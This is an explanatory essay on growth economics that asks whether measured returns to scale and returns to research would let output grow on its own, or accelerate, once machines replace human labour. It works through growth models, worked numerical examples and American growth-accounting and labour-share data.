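# Do measured returns to scale allow self-sustaining growth once machines replace labour?

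## Output, inputs and returns to scale

Economic growth is a rise in the quantity of goods and services that an economy produces. Output per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, and Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks it distinctly possible that machines able to do everything people do would break that pattern. This is because an economy can invest part of its output in more machines, but no rich country has found a way to use output to increase its number of working-age adults. Once every worker has plenty of equipment, more equipment adds little, so growth fades unless the population keeps growing or technology keeps improving.

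A factory that makes machines, and needs only machines to run it, can produce both the equipment for a second factory and the machines to staff it. The two factories can then produce two more. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of growth models with full automation, concludes that automating production alone would raise the growth rate dramatically. Whether an actual economy would behave this way depends mainly on how much output rises when inputs rise, which economists have tried to measure.

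### A small economy in numbers

A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The usual starting point is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Here Y is annual output, K is capital (machines, buildings, equipment), L is labour, A is the level of technology, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If A is 1 and α is one third, an economy with 100 machines and 100 workers produces 100 units a year.

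If output starts at 100, doubling the machines alone raises it to 126, doubling the workers alone raises it to 159, and doubling both raises it to exactly 200.

The exponents determine these results. The *output elasticity* of capital is about one third, meaning that a 1% rise in capital, with labour unchanged, raises output by about a third of 1%. The output elasticity of labour is two thirds. (Doubling capital takes about seventy successive 1% rises, each adding about a third of 1% to output, which brings output to 126.) *Returns to scale* are the percentage rise in output when all the listed inputs rise by 1%. In this function they equal the sum of the exponents, which is one, so returns to scale are constant. Doubling both inputs would multiply output by 2.14 if the exponents were 0.4 and 0.7 (increasing returns), and by 1.87 if they were 0.3 and 0.6 (decreasing returns).

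Economists usually start from constant returns, where doubling all the listed inputs doubles output, because of a thought experiment. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, writes that a firm can double the output of a computer factory by building an equivalent factory across the street and filling it with equivalent workers and materials. The second factory should produce as much as the first. This is a benchmark rather than a measurement, and leaving an input off the list changes the answer.

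In the same small economy, one more machine would add about a third of a unit of output, and one more worker about two thirds. If competition sets the pay of each input equal to what one more unit of it would add, the owners of the 100 machines earn 33 units and the workers earn 67. The fraction of income that goes to each input, called its *factor share*, then equals its exponent, which is why so many estimates of elasticities start from income data. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a longer guide to the same literature, put capital's share in developed countries at about one third and roughly constant over time.

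Economists call the remaining term, A, *total factor productivity*. It is the part of output that the measured inputs do not explain. If output rises from 100 to 110 while the economy still has 100 machines and 100 workers, A must have risen by 10%. It serves as a measure of technology, but it also includes anything else the input figures miss.

### Why accumulation alone runs out

Solow's *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956) shows what happens when people save a constant fraction of output and turn it into capital. Suppose the 100 workers save a fifth of output, one unit of output makes one machine, 5% of machines wear out each year, and technology and the workforce don't change.

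| Machines | Output | Investment | Wear | Growth of output in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 4.8% |
| 200 | 126 | 25 | 10 | 2.5% |
| 400 | 159 | 32 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 800 | 200 | 40 | 40 | 0% |

Eight times as many machines produce only twice the output. At the start, an extra machine adds about a third of a unit a year, but with 800 machines it adds only a twelfth. This decline is called *diminishing returns* to capital. Wear grows in proportion to the number of machines, and in the bottom row all investment goes to replacing what wears out.

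If the workers save two fifths of output instead of one fifth, output rises to 283 but then stops growing. Solow's Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After* (1987), gives the general result: a higher saving rate raises the level of output, and its growth rate for a while, but the permanent growth rate of output per worker depends entirely on technological progress. If the workforce grows by 1% a year, machines and total output eventually grow by 1% a year too, so output per worker stays constant.

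The historical record fits this reasonably well. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the capital stock has grown roughly in line with output since the Industrial Revolution, while capital has earned only around a quarter of income. If that share equals the elasticity of output with respect to capital, capital growth accounts for about a quarter of output growth, and most of the rise in output must have come from other sources.

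Constant returns to scale mean that doubling both capital and labour doubles output, but investment increases only capital. Returns to capital alone are one third in this example, far below one, so growth dies out. Solow and Paul Samuelson had earlier proved a theorem about balanced growth that seemed to contradict one of Solow's 1956 results. Solow explained the difference in a footnote. The theorem assumed that every commodity helps to produce every other, whereas in the new model "capital cannot be used to produce labor", a restriction that full automation would remove.

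Diminishing returns stop growth only if the return on an extra machine falls so far that saving can no longer keep up with wear and the growth of the workforce. Solow drew one case in which returns diminish throughout but never fall that far, so capital per worker rises without limit. Whether this can happen depends on how easily the production function lets machines substitute for workers, and a Cobb-Douglas function rules it out.

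### What output can buy, and what it cannot

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls an input *accumulable* if more output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable in every growth model. Land is a *fixed* input, meaning that investment cannot raise its total quantity. Solow deliberately left land out of his model and noted that scarce land would mean decreasing returns to capital and labour together. Human labour today falls between the two categories, because the workforce can grow but more investment does not make it grow.

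If 100 machine workers replace the 100 human workers, and each does one person's work, costs one unit of output and wears out at the same 5% a year, output is still 100. The economy invests 20 units and loses 10 of its 200 machines to wear, so it gains 10 machines, half of them equipment and half machine workers, and grows by 5%. About fourteen years later it has 400 machines and an output of 200. It then invests 40 units, loses 20 machines and again grows by 5%. The exponents are the same as before, but investment now increases both inputs in the formula.

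Economists call this the AK model, and Jones traces early versions of it to John von Neumann in the 1940s. Its growth rate is the saving rate times output per machine, minus the rate of wear, which here is 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 5%. In Trammell and Korinek's version, where machines make machines, output per machine is "how many machines a machine can build per year". Raising the saving rate from a fifth to two fifths lifts growth from 5% to 15% and keeps it there, whereas in the economy with human workers the same change produced only a one-time rise in output. The general threshold for such growth depends only on the returns to scale in the inputs that can be accumulated.

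Labour may once have been accumulable, because when food was scarce, more output meant more food and so more people, who had more ideas about production. Davidson uses this loop to explain why world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and then only a few hundred to reach 3%. From about 1880, families in the richer countries had fewer children as incomes rose, which ended the loop. The evidence for the early part of this story is thin. Davidson cites Michael Kremer's comparison of five isolated regions, whose levels of technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BCE. A random ordering has only a 1 in 120 chance of matching, but five regions are few, and large landmasses differ from small ones in more than population. As Davidson acknowledges, the ancient figures are highly uncertain, and most research on very long-run growth favours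 a single jump around the Industrial Revolution over a smooth acceleration.

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) distinguishes ideas from machines and people by whether they are *rival*. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, as with a machine or an hour of a worker's time. A design is *non-rival* because any number of factories can use it at once. Romer imagines a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering on a 20-megabyte disk drive and makes it in one factory with 100 workers. Adding a second factory with another 100 workers doubles the storage produced without further design work. If the firm had spent 20,000 hours on the design, it could have made a 30-megabyte drive in the same factory. Doubling the factory, the workers and the engineering hours therefore triples the storage produced.

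In this example, physical inputs alone give constant returns, and physical inputs together with ideas give increasing returns. Ideas enter the production function through A, which multiplies the output of every machine and worker and doesn't have to be divided among them. This is also how income per person can keep rising in an economy like today's. In Jones's illustration, one more computer makes one worker more productive, while the code for the first spreadsheet could make any number of workers more productive.

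If Romer is right, returns to scale have always been increasing, yet growth has stayed near 2% per person. This is probably because researchers are people. Higher output does not produce more researchers the way it produces more machines, so the pace of new ideas depends partly on population. If machines did research, higher output could also produce more ideas, which would raise output further. The strength of this feedback loop would depend on how much each addition to research raises productivity. Romer's example, in which doubling the engineering effort improves the drive by half, is not evidence of this, because he chose the numbers to illustrate the logic.

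### Whether growth continues, whether it accelerates, and how fast it is

Arguments about automation and growth often slide between these questions, and the answers can come apart.

The machine economy above keeps growing with no additional people and no new technology, so its growth is self-sustaining. Its growth rate stays at 5% a year unless something else changes, such as the quality of the machines. If output per machine improves by 2% a year, output grows by about 7% a year at the start (5% from additional machines and 2% from better ones), by about 9% after ten years and by about 12% after twenty, because better machines also leave more output to invest. Growth can accelerate even more if a larger economy does more research and the research feeds back strongly enough that the growth rate rises with the level of output. Economists call this hyperbolic growth, and its equations reach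 infinite output at a finite date. Trammell and Korinek point out that basic physics rules out both infinite output and eternal exponential growth. An economy could still grow hyperbolically for some time, until land, energy or something else limits it.

How fast an economy grows is a separate question from whether its growth accelerates. If each machine in the small economy produced 2 units a year instead of half a unit, the economy would grow by 35% a year, still without accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, analyse a more realistic model of this kind, with constant returns and no technological progress. Growth in that model can settle above 30% a year if people save enough and an AI system that replaces a worker is cheap enough to build. Growth can also accelerate for decades and stay slow. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and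 Future A.I.*, run a simulation that extends the historical pattern of automation in American business. Growth rises for at least fifty years but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, because the tasks that still need people hold back the rest of the economy.

"Explosive growth" usually refers to speed. Davidson defines it as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Thirty percent is about ten times the present rate. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, also use the 30% figure. Erdil and Besiroglu require gross world product to exceed 130% of its highest level in any previous year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count. In a shorter companion piece, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Davidson says the world economy doubles every 20 to 30 years at 3% annual growth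 and every two to three years at 30%.

The 30% threshold is a convention, and nothing in the equations changes at that rate. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's whose forecasts prompted the work, used a looser range of roughly 20–30%. An economy growing at 15% a year would fall short of both, though it would double every five years.

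## The threshold for growth that sustains itself

The economy of 100 machines and 100 machine workers grew at a steady 5% a year because investment enlarged both inputs, and doubling both doubled output. To see what happens when doubling the inputs does a little more or a little less than that, put everything that investment can enlarge into a single stock, K, and write

Y = A · K^d

The exponent d measures the returns to scale in only the inputs that can be accumulated (K), with technology (A) held fixed. When production needs people, K is ordinary capital and d is about a third. If machines do all the work, K also includes the machine workers. In that case, d is 1 if a second, identical factory produces as much as the first.

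### With technology fixed

If the economy saves a fraction s of its output, and a fraction δ of K wears out each year, then

growth rate of K = s · A · K^(d−1) − δ

The first term is investment per unit of K. When d is below 1, this term shrinks as K grows, until investment only covers wear and growth stops. When d is exactly 1, K drops out of the formula and growth continues at s · A − δ, provided that saving outruns wear. When d is above 1, a larger stock grows faster than a smaller one, so growth accelerates. (An economy that starts too small for its investment to cover wear would shrink instead.)

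The table applies this to the machine economy, which saves a fifth of its output, loses 5% of its machines a year and starts with half a unit of output per machine.

| d | Growth of output at the start | After 50 years | After 100 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 2.9% | 2.0% | Stops at 512 times the starting output |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | Continues at 5% |
| 1.1 | 5.5% | 9.9% | 26% | Infinite output after 139 years |

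The three economies are hard to tell apart at the start. Growth that fades can still produce a very large expansion. Output in the top row becomes 512 times larger, which would take more than 300 years at 2% annual growth.

### When output also buys research

In a semi-endogenous growth model, research raises productivity but ideas get harder to find as productivity rises. The usual equation for this is

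(dA/dt)/A ∝ A^(−φ) · I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of technology, I is research input, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Doubling research input multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. This is less than 2 if λ is below 1, as it can be because research doesn't divide perfectly among more researchers. Doubling A, the level of technology, divides the growth rate by 2^φ.

For technology to grow at a steady rate, these effects have to cancel, so φ times the growth rate of A must equal λ times the growth rate of I. In the long run, productivity therefore grows λ/φ times as fast as research input. This ratio is r, the returns to research. If r is 0.32, doubling research input eventually raises productivity by about 25%.

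Suppose that machines do the research, so that the amount of research grows in proportion to the output spent on it, and that the economy has become 1% larger. It can build 1% more machines, which raise output by d%. It can also do 1% more research, which eventually raises output by r%. The initial 1% has produced a further d + r percent. If d + r is below 1, each round of reinvestment adds a smaller percentage than the one before, and growth fades. If the sum is 1, growth continues at the same rate, and if it is above 1, growth accelerates.

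Erdil and Besiroglu turn this reasoning into a proof. The growth rate of output is the growth rate of A plus d times the growth rate of K. If constant shares of output go to research and to machines, and nothing wears out, the two growth rates are proportional to

A^(−φ) · Y^λ (for A) and A^(1/d) · Y^(1−1/d) (for K)

The expression for K is just output per unit of K, rewritten using Y = A · K^d. At a given level of output, better technology slows research, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. It also speeds up accumulation, because a smaller stock of machines now produces that output and the same investment enlarges it by a larger percentage. The right weighting makes these two effects of A offset each other exactly. Erdil and Besiroglu use the fact that a weighted arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean with the same weights, put a weight of 1/(1 + dφ) on the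 research term, and get

growth rate of Y ≥ constant × Y^((r + d − 1)/(1/φ + d))

The denominator of the exponent is always positive, so the exponent's sign depends on whether r + d exceeds 1. If it does, the growth rate rises with the level of output, and output in the equations reaches infinity at a finite date. If r + d is exactly 1, the economy can grow exponentially. The formula gives a lower bound on the growth rate. Once technology and capital grow in a fixed proportion to each other, it also gives the actual rate, up to a constant.

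A lower bound can't show that growth fades when the sum is below 1. Trammell and Korinek get there by a different route, using other symbols. In their version output is proportional to A · K^α, and the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(−β) · K^ξ. If the capital stock stays proportional to output, then K is proportional to A · K^α, and so to A^(1/(1−α)). Putting this into the research equation makes the growth rate of technology proportional to

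A^(ξ/(1−α) − β)

Growth is therefore hyperbolic if ξ/(1−α) > β. Their α and β correspond to d and φ, and their ξ corresponds to λ when machines do all the research. The condition becomes λ/(1−d) > φ, which rearranges to r + d > 1, where r = λ/φ. If the inequality is reversed, output grows like a fixed power of time. It never stops rising, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

Their shortcut gives the correct threshold but overstates how quickly growth accelerates beyond it. When growth accelerates, capital grows more slowly than output, and Erdil and Besiroglu's exponent accounts for this.

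The condition goes back to a 2019 chapter by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. The published proof was wrong, but the condition still holds. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, credits Trammell with spotting the error and supplying a correct proof, then presents a neater one that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced in December 2025. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the condition to an economy with several research sectors, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Their version has a similar structure, in which a technological feedback loop and an economic one must together overcome the diminishing returns to ideas.

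### The condition in numbers

Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be 0.32, an estimate from American data on research and productivity, and from this they get a break-even value of 0.68 for d. The rest of the arithmetic below isn't in their paper and comes from putting r = 0.32 and λ = 1 into their formula.

| d | d + r | Effect on output of doubling all accumulable physical inputs | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
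| 0.35 (capital alone) | 0.67 | +27% | Fades |
| 0.68 | 1.00 | +60% | Steady |
| 1 | 1.32 | +100% | Accelerates |

The middle row shows that the condition is easy to meet. Growth could sustain itself even if doubling every factory and every machine worker raised output by as little as 60%, because research would make up the difference. In the top row, machines do the research but production still needs a fixed number of people, so growth fades. Ignoring wear, the growth rate halves each time output rises about fourfold.

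With d at 1 the exponent is 0.32/1.32, or about 0.24, and the growth rate doubles only after output has risen about 17-fold. An economy that starts at 5% a year takes about 41 years to reach 10%, another 21 to reach 20% and another 10 to reach 40%. (In their main text, Erdil and Besiroglu give a simpler equation whose exponent is the returns to scale themselves. Read literally, that would make it 9-fold, but their own derivation supports the slower figure.)

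The choice of λ = 1 matters a great deal here. Whether growth accelerates depends only on the ratio r, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on the separate values of λ and φ. With r still at 0.32, output has to rise 35-fold before the growth rate doubles if λ is 0.5, and roughly 9,000-fold if λ is 0.1. Trammell and Korinek point out that the study behind the usual estimate of r doesn't show whether λ and φ are both very low or both high. The evidence that puts an economy above the threshold therefore places almost no limit on how fast or slowly growth would accelerate.

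The threshold also depends on how technology enters the production function. Erdil and Besiroglu first try a more general argument, in which technology is one of several accumulable inputs that the economy has to expand in fixed proportions. With constant returns to the physical inputs, this argument guarantees accelerating growth only if r is above one half, and the estimate is 0.32. They get the easier condition by assuming that A multiplies the output of every machine, so machines remain useful even if their number grows much faster than ideas improve. This assumption is standard, and Romer's account of ideas as non-rival is a good reason for it. But if better designs and more machines were useful only in fixed proportions, an r of 0.32 would no longer guarantee accelerating growth.

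The proof also holds the shares of output going to machines and research constant, although people might save less as they get richer. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that, unless markets fail badly, it's enough that some pattern of saving would produce accelerating growth. This doesn't seem quite sufficient, since people could prefer a different pattern. Trammell and Korinek have a better answer, at least for an economy where machines make machines and technology keeps improving. The return on saving rises so steeply there that the saving rate can't fall fast enough to stop the acceleration, unless people's willingness to trade consumption now for consumption later falls towards zero.

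### Why growth with human workers needs more people

In an economy that relies on human researchers, r drops out of the sum. If the economy doubles its output, it can spend twice as much on research, but if researchers' pay has also doubled, it employs the same number of them. It can still use the extra output to buy machines, so the feedback from output to inputs is d alone, or about a third.

If the number of researchers is constant, I in the research equation stays fixed while A rises, so the growth rate of technology falls towards zero. Only more researchers can offset this, and in the long run their number can't grow faster than the population. If the population grows by n percent a year, technology eventually grows by r × n percent a year. With r at 0.32 and population growth of 1%, technology grows by 0.32% a year. Output per person grows by about 0.46%, because capital grows along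 with output, assuming an output elasticity of capital of 0.3.

Growth can run well above this for a long time if a rising share of people goes into research, as it has, but that share can't go above 100%. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) adds research to Solow's model. In that version, saving more or moving more resources into research raises the level of output and changes the path towards it, but lasting growth depends on population growth and on the elasticities in the research equation.

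Erdil and Besiroglu use this to explain why limits on human population growth have kept economic growth from staying much above about 3% a year. They take parameters from two meta-analyses, which imply an r of 1 instead of 0.32, and conclude that output grows about 1.5 times as fast as population. That figure appears to be a mistake, because output and capital must grow at the same rate in steady growth, and their own formula for capital gives 2.4 times. Population growth still limits output growth, but less tightly than they suggest.

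In favour of the semi-endogenous model, Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the growth rate of global output stopped rising in the mid-twentieth century, as population growth slowed in middle- and high-income countries. The model can also account for the acceleration of growth in the distant past, when the available technology limited the size of the population. But they admit that good evidence for choosing between growth theories is hard to find, and that institutions may matter more than any of these factors.

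The main alternatives are "fully endogenous" models, in which a constant population can sustain constant growth. These models need another explanation for why growth didn't speed up as the number of researchers rose. Trammell and Korinek describe two possibilities. Research may have a maximum speed, perhaps because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Firms may also hold back on research because the faster new products arrive, the less time each innovator has to profit before a rival replaces it.

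In the limiting case where technology can grow no faster than some fixed rate, however many machines do research, λ and φ are both effectively zero, so r is undefined and the d + r condition doesn't apply. Even so, Trammell and Korinek find that if machines also replace labour in production, the growth rate of output rises exponentially. Output is still finite at every date.

### The knife edge

Steady exponential growth without population growth requires d + r to equal exactly 1, the kind of requirement economists call a *knife edge*. Growth eventually fades if the sum is 0.99 and eventually accelerates if it is 1.01. No measurement could tell these sums apart, and a true value of exactly 1 would be a strange coincidence.

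The objection is a good one against steady growth at d + r = 1, but it is weaker against d = 1, because the possibility of building an identical second factory gives a reason to expect exactly 1. There is no similar reason to expect a particular value of r, and if d is 1, any positive r takes the sum above 1. Trammell and Korinek accordingly find that if machines can substitute for labour well enough in production and also do research, growth is hyperbolic whatever the values of the research parameters. A machine economy that grows at 5% forever is therefore unlikely in this model, because it would have to be unable to buy any improvement in its technology.

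The semi-endogenous model with human workers gives steady growth for a wide range of sums, not just 1, because steady population growth drives growth in everything else. But this assumes the population grows at a constant percentage rate indefinitely, which is about as exact a requirement as a sum of exactly 1.

The knife-edge objection doesn't apply directly to accelerating growth, which occurs at any value above 1. The prediction is fragile only if the estimates lie close to that threshold, and d = 1 with r = 0.32 exceeds it by a fair margin. Close to the threshold, accelerating and exponential growth also differ little in practice. If d were 0.73, the sum would be 1.05 and, with λ at 1, the growth rate would double only after output had risen about two-million-fold. Growth would therefore look exponential for as long as anyone was likely to observe it.

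### What an infinity in the equations means

With d at 1, r at 0.32 and λ at 1, the economy that starts at 5% growth reaches infinite output after about 82 years. One year before that date, its output is about 80 million times the starting level and doubles in two months. One day before, output doubles in about four hours. Long before then, the equations stop describing anything that could happen, if only because building a factory takes longer than these doubling times.

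In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recounts this prediction, which von Foerster did not really believe, as Time reported in 1960. The curve relied on larger populations growing faster, a relationship that broke down decades before the predicted date as families became smaller. The fit may have described past growth correctly, but its end date was worthless as a forecast.

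The threshold still has value. Li and colleagues study the research equation with software as the only thing that improves. Better software does more research, which produces better software. No physical inputs are involved, so their condition is r > 1, which is the d + r condition with d at zero. When they let improvements arrive at random times instead of smoothly, the threshold stays the same, but the date of the singularity becomes uncertain. Adding a fixed delay between an improvement and its effect on further research, however short, removes the singularity. Software quality is then finite on every date, but growth still accelerates without limit because the logarithm of quality is multiplied by roughly r over each delay.

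A stronger restriction would be a minimum time for each round of improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) considers it very unlikely that this time could shrink arbitrarily close to zero. While the time is still shrinking towards its minimum, growth accelerates roughly as the hyperbolic equations describe. Once the minimum is reached, growth becomes exponential at machine speed, and later the level of technology may also reach a limit. On this view, the hyperbolic model could be right only for the period before the minimum is reached.

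Even within the model, being above the threshold doesn't determine when the singularity will happen. Li and colleagues consider somebody who knows that the exponent is positive but thinks it may be very close to zero. That person can be certain that the singularity will happen, but the average wait they should expect is infinite.

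## Growth-accounting estimates for capital and labour

The usual value of d while production still needs people, about a third, comes mainly from income data. The same data drive *growth accounting*, a procedure that Solow introduced in 1957. It subtracts the growth of inputs, weighted by their shares of income, from the growth of output:

growth of A = growth of Y − (capital's share × growth of K) − (labour's share × growth of L)

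Whatever is left over counts as growth in total factor productivity.

### The calculation for 2025

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives the official American figures for private businesses outside farming. In 2025 their output grew by 2.6%, their capital by 2.7% and their labour by 1.1%. Capital per hour worked rose by 2.3% and contributed 0.9 percentage points to the growth of output per hour. This implies a weight of about 0.39 for capital, which leaves 0.61 for labour.

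| | Growth in 2025 | Weight | Contribution to output growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 2.7% | 0.39 | 1.05 points |
| Labour | 1.1% | 0.61 | 0.67 points |
| Productivity (the remainder) | | | 0.88 points |
| Output | 2.6% | | 2.60 points |

The bureau itself reports productivity growth of 0.8%, because it works from unrounded figures. Over the whole period from 1987 to 2025, output grew by 2.9% a year and productivity by 0.9%, so productivity accounted for a little under a third of output growth.

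The bureau weights the hours of each group of workers by the group's pay, so measured labour rises when work shifts towards groups who earn more, such as people with more education. Hours worked rose by only 0.4% in 2025, and the rest of the increase in labour came from this kind of shift. The bureau weights machines and buildings by what a firm would have to pay to rent them for a year, which is roughly the return that the money could have earned elsewhere plus the value that the asset loses. With a 7% return, a $1,000 computer that loses 30% of its value in a year would rent for $370, and a $1,000 building that loses 3% would rent for $100. An extra dollar's worth of computers therefore adds more to measured capital than an extra dollar's worth of buildings.

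Because productivity growth is calculated as a remainder, any error in the other figures also affects it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published in November, raised the estimate of 2025 output growth in nonfarm business from 2.5% to 2.7%. If the input estimates are unchanged, this 0.2-percentage-point revision raises the year's productivity growth by a quarter.

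### Why the elasticities sum to one

Growth accounting uses income shares in place of output elasticities. *Office of Productivity and Technology*, part of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of methods, lists perfectly competitive markets and constant returns to scale in production as assumptions behind this step.

The assumption that each input is paid what its last unit adds goes together with the assumption of constant returns to scale. If the elasticities of capital and labour summed to 1.1, these payments would cost 110% of output. If they summed to 0.9, growth accounting would have to assign the remaining tenth of output to someone.

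The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates the rents on capital in a way that makes the weights on capital and labour sum to one. It starts with the income that capital receives and solves for the rate of return at which the rents on all of an industry's assets add up to that income. Payments to capital and labour then account for the whole value of output, apart from some taxes, so the weights would sum to one even if doubling every input tripled output.

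The 2025 figures show that growth accounting can reveal little about returns to scale. With elasticities of 0.39 and 0.61, which sum to 1, inputs explain 1.7 percentage points of growth and productivity explains 0.9. With elasticities of 0.59 and 0.92, which sum to about 1.5, inputs explain all 2.6 points and productivity does not grow. Both versions fit the data exactly. Few economists would believe the second, but their reasons have to come from outside growth accounting.

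Market power adds another complication. A firm with little competition can charge more than it costs to produce one more unit, and the ratio of price to that cost is its *markup*. For a firm that minimises its costs and takes the price of its inputs as given,

output elasticity of an input = markup × that input's share of revenue

Suppose a firm spends 60% of its revenue on labour and 30% on capital, and keeps 10% as profit. With a markup of 1.11, its output elasticities are 0.67 for labour and 0.33 for capital, so returns to scale are constant. With a markup of 1.25, they are 0.75 and 0.375, so returns to scale are 1.125. The firm's accounts are identical in both cases, so distinguishing them requires measuring the markup or estimating how output responds to inputs.

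### How large is capital's share?

American workers received 63.7% of GDP in 2000 and 56.8% in 2023, according to FRED's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*, which reproduces Penn World Table data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts labour's share of nonfarm business output at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947. If capital received the rest, its share would be 43% by the 2023 figure and 47% by the 2026 figure.

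Both those numbers are higher than the weight of 0.39 in the official growth accounts, partly because the remainder includes sales taxes and other taxes on production, which go to neither capital nor labour. Several other choices also affect the figure.

A self-employed plumber earns a single income that pays for both the plumber's time and the van. Suppose employees receive 55% of an economy's income, owners of capital 35% and the self-employed 10%. Capital's share is 45% if all self-employment income counts as capital income, and 39% if it divides in the same proportions as the rest. The bureau's labour share assumes instead that the self-employed earn as much per hour as employees. Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, cites evidence that this method exaggerates the fall in labour's share, and instead takes the split between labour and capital from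 corporations, where owners' work and capital are easier to separate.

Capital's share of income can be measured before subtracting depreciation (the *gross* share) or after (the *net* share). A company whose software wears out quickly has a high gross share, because it needs a large income from the software to pay for replacements, but its net share may be low. Rognlie prefers net shares for studying inequality, since nobody can consume the income that replaces worn-out equipment, but says that gross shares more directly reflect the structure of production. The gross share is also the right one for the growth conditions here, because the equation for capital subtracts depreciation separately.

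Housing accounts for most of the long-run change in the net share. In the G7 economies, Rognlie finds that net capital income from housing rose from about 3% to 9% of the total between 1948 and 2010, while that from the rest of the private sector fell from 23% to 20%. Houses provide shelter but don't build machines, so a rise in rents is little evidence of whether machines could sustain growth. The official growth accounts leave out owner-occupied homes, though they include rented ones.

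Software, research and other intangible assets are harder to account for, because labour's measured share depends on whether spending on them counts as a running cost or an investment. Suppose a company sells goods worth 100 and pays its workers 65, including 10 to programmers who write software for its own use. If the software counts as a running cost, output is 100 and labour's share is 65%. If it counts as an investment, it adds 10 to output and to capital income, and labour's share falls to 59% even though pay is unchanged.

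The United States gradually moved from the first treatment to the second, starting in 1999. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, find that this change explains the entire observed decline in the American labour share. They also object to assigning all the income from such investments to capital, because some of it may be deferred pay for the people who created the asset (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Has the Labor Share Declined*, 2019). Karabarbounis (2024), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, nevertheless treats the decline as real and also finds it in other countries and in various industries.

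In a growth model, software belongs in K because firms can buy more of it with output. But if K also includes research, as it does in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures, the same contribution must not also appear in A. The bureau estimates that business capital grew by 2.7% in 2024, with intellectual property contributing 1.6 percentage points, including 0.7 from research and development. If d is based on this measure of capital and r measures the full effect of research, adding them would count some research twice. The bureau tries to separate the two effects by treating the benefits to the firms that pay for research as a return on capital, and attributing a further 0.2 percentage points of annual productivity growth to benefits that spill over to other firms.

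Lumping different kinds of capital together can also distort firm-level estimates. Coyle, Bournakis and Mei (2026) find in *Heterogeneous Capital and the Productivity of UK Manufacturing Firms* that doing so tends to overstate output elasticities.

The largest adjustment separates profits from capital's income. Barkai (2020), in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, calculates capital's income by multiplying the value of American corporations' capital by the return investors require. Anything left after paying labour, capital and taxes is pure profit. AcaWiki's summary of a 2016 draft of the paper gives the shares.

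| Share of corporate value added | 1984 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 65.3% | 58.6% |
| Required return on capital | 24.2% | 16.9% |
| Pure profit | 2.2% | 15.7% |
| Indirect taxes | 8.4% | 8.8% |

Treating profit as capital income and leaving out taxes gives capital an elasticity of 0.36 in 2014. If profit instead comes from market power and returns to scale are constant, the elasticity is capital's share of costs, which is 0.22.

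Barkai's method depends heavily on the required return, which nobody observes directly. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, in *Accounting for Factorless Income* (2018), apply similar reasoning to a longer period and find that it implies profits were even higher in the 1960s and 1970s than they are now. They doubt this, and suggest that the usual methods may mismeasure the cost of capital. So 0.22 is probably a low estimate. The disagreement also makes a rising capital share weak evidence that machines are already replacing people. Rognlie attributes most of the movement in the American share outside housing to markups, and finds that the accumulation of equipment and buildings cannot explain its recent rise.

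### Land inside the capital figures

Official capital input includes land, which investment can't create. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that land input in nonfarm business grew by 0.8% a year between 1987 and 2024, compared with 3.4% for all assets. Measured land input can grow even if the country's total land area doesn't, because businesses can take over land from other uses and because the bureau bases its figures for nonfarm industries on the values in companies' tax returns.

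Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that less than 5% of income goes to natural resources and that this share has not risen appreciably. Subtracting 0.05 from the official capital weight of 0.39 leaves about 0.34 for capital that an economy can build. This is close to the traditional one-third, but the match is partly coincidental, because excluding pure profits would lower the figure further.

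Housing income is harder to divide because rent pays for both the building and the land. Rognlie thinks scarcer land and more expensive construction explain much of the rise in housing's share. If so, counting all housing income as a return on reproducible capital would overstate what further investment could achieve.

### Could capital's true elasticity be much larger?

Income shares measure only what the owner of a machine receives. If other firms also learn something useful from a firm's investment, the economy gains more than the firm does, and nobody pays the firm for the difference. Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this possibility in *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth* (1986), four years before the paper that treated ideas as the product of deliberate research.

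A simple spillover model adds the average capital stock of all firms to each firm's production function. If one firm alone increases its capital by 1%, its output rises by a third of 1%. If every firm does so, each also learns from the others, and output might rise by two thirds of 1%, or by a full 1%. Each firm can still have constant returns in its own inputs and markets can still be competitive, so the income data would be the same whether the spillover was large or zero.

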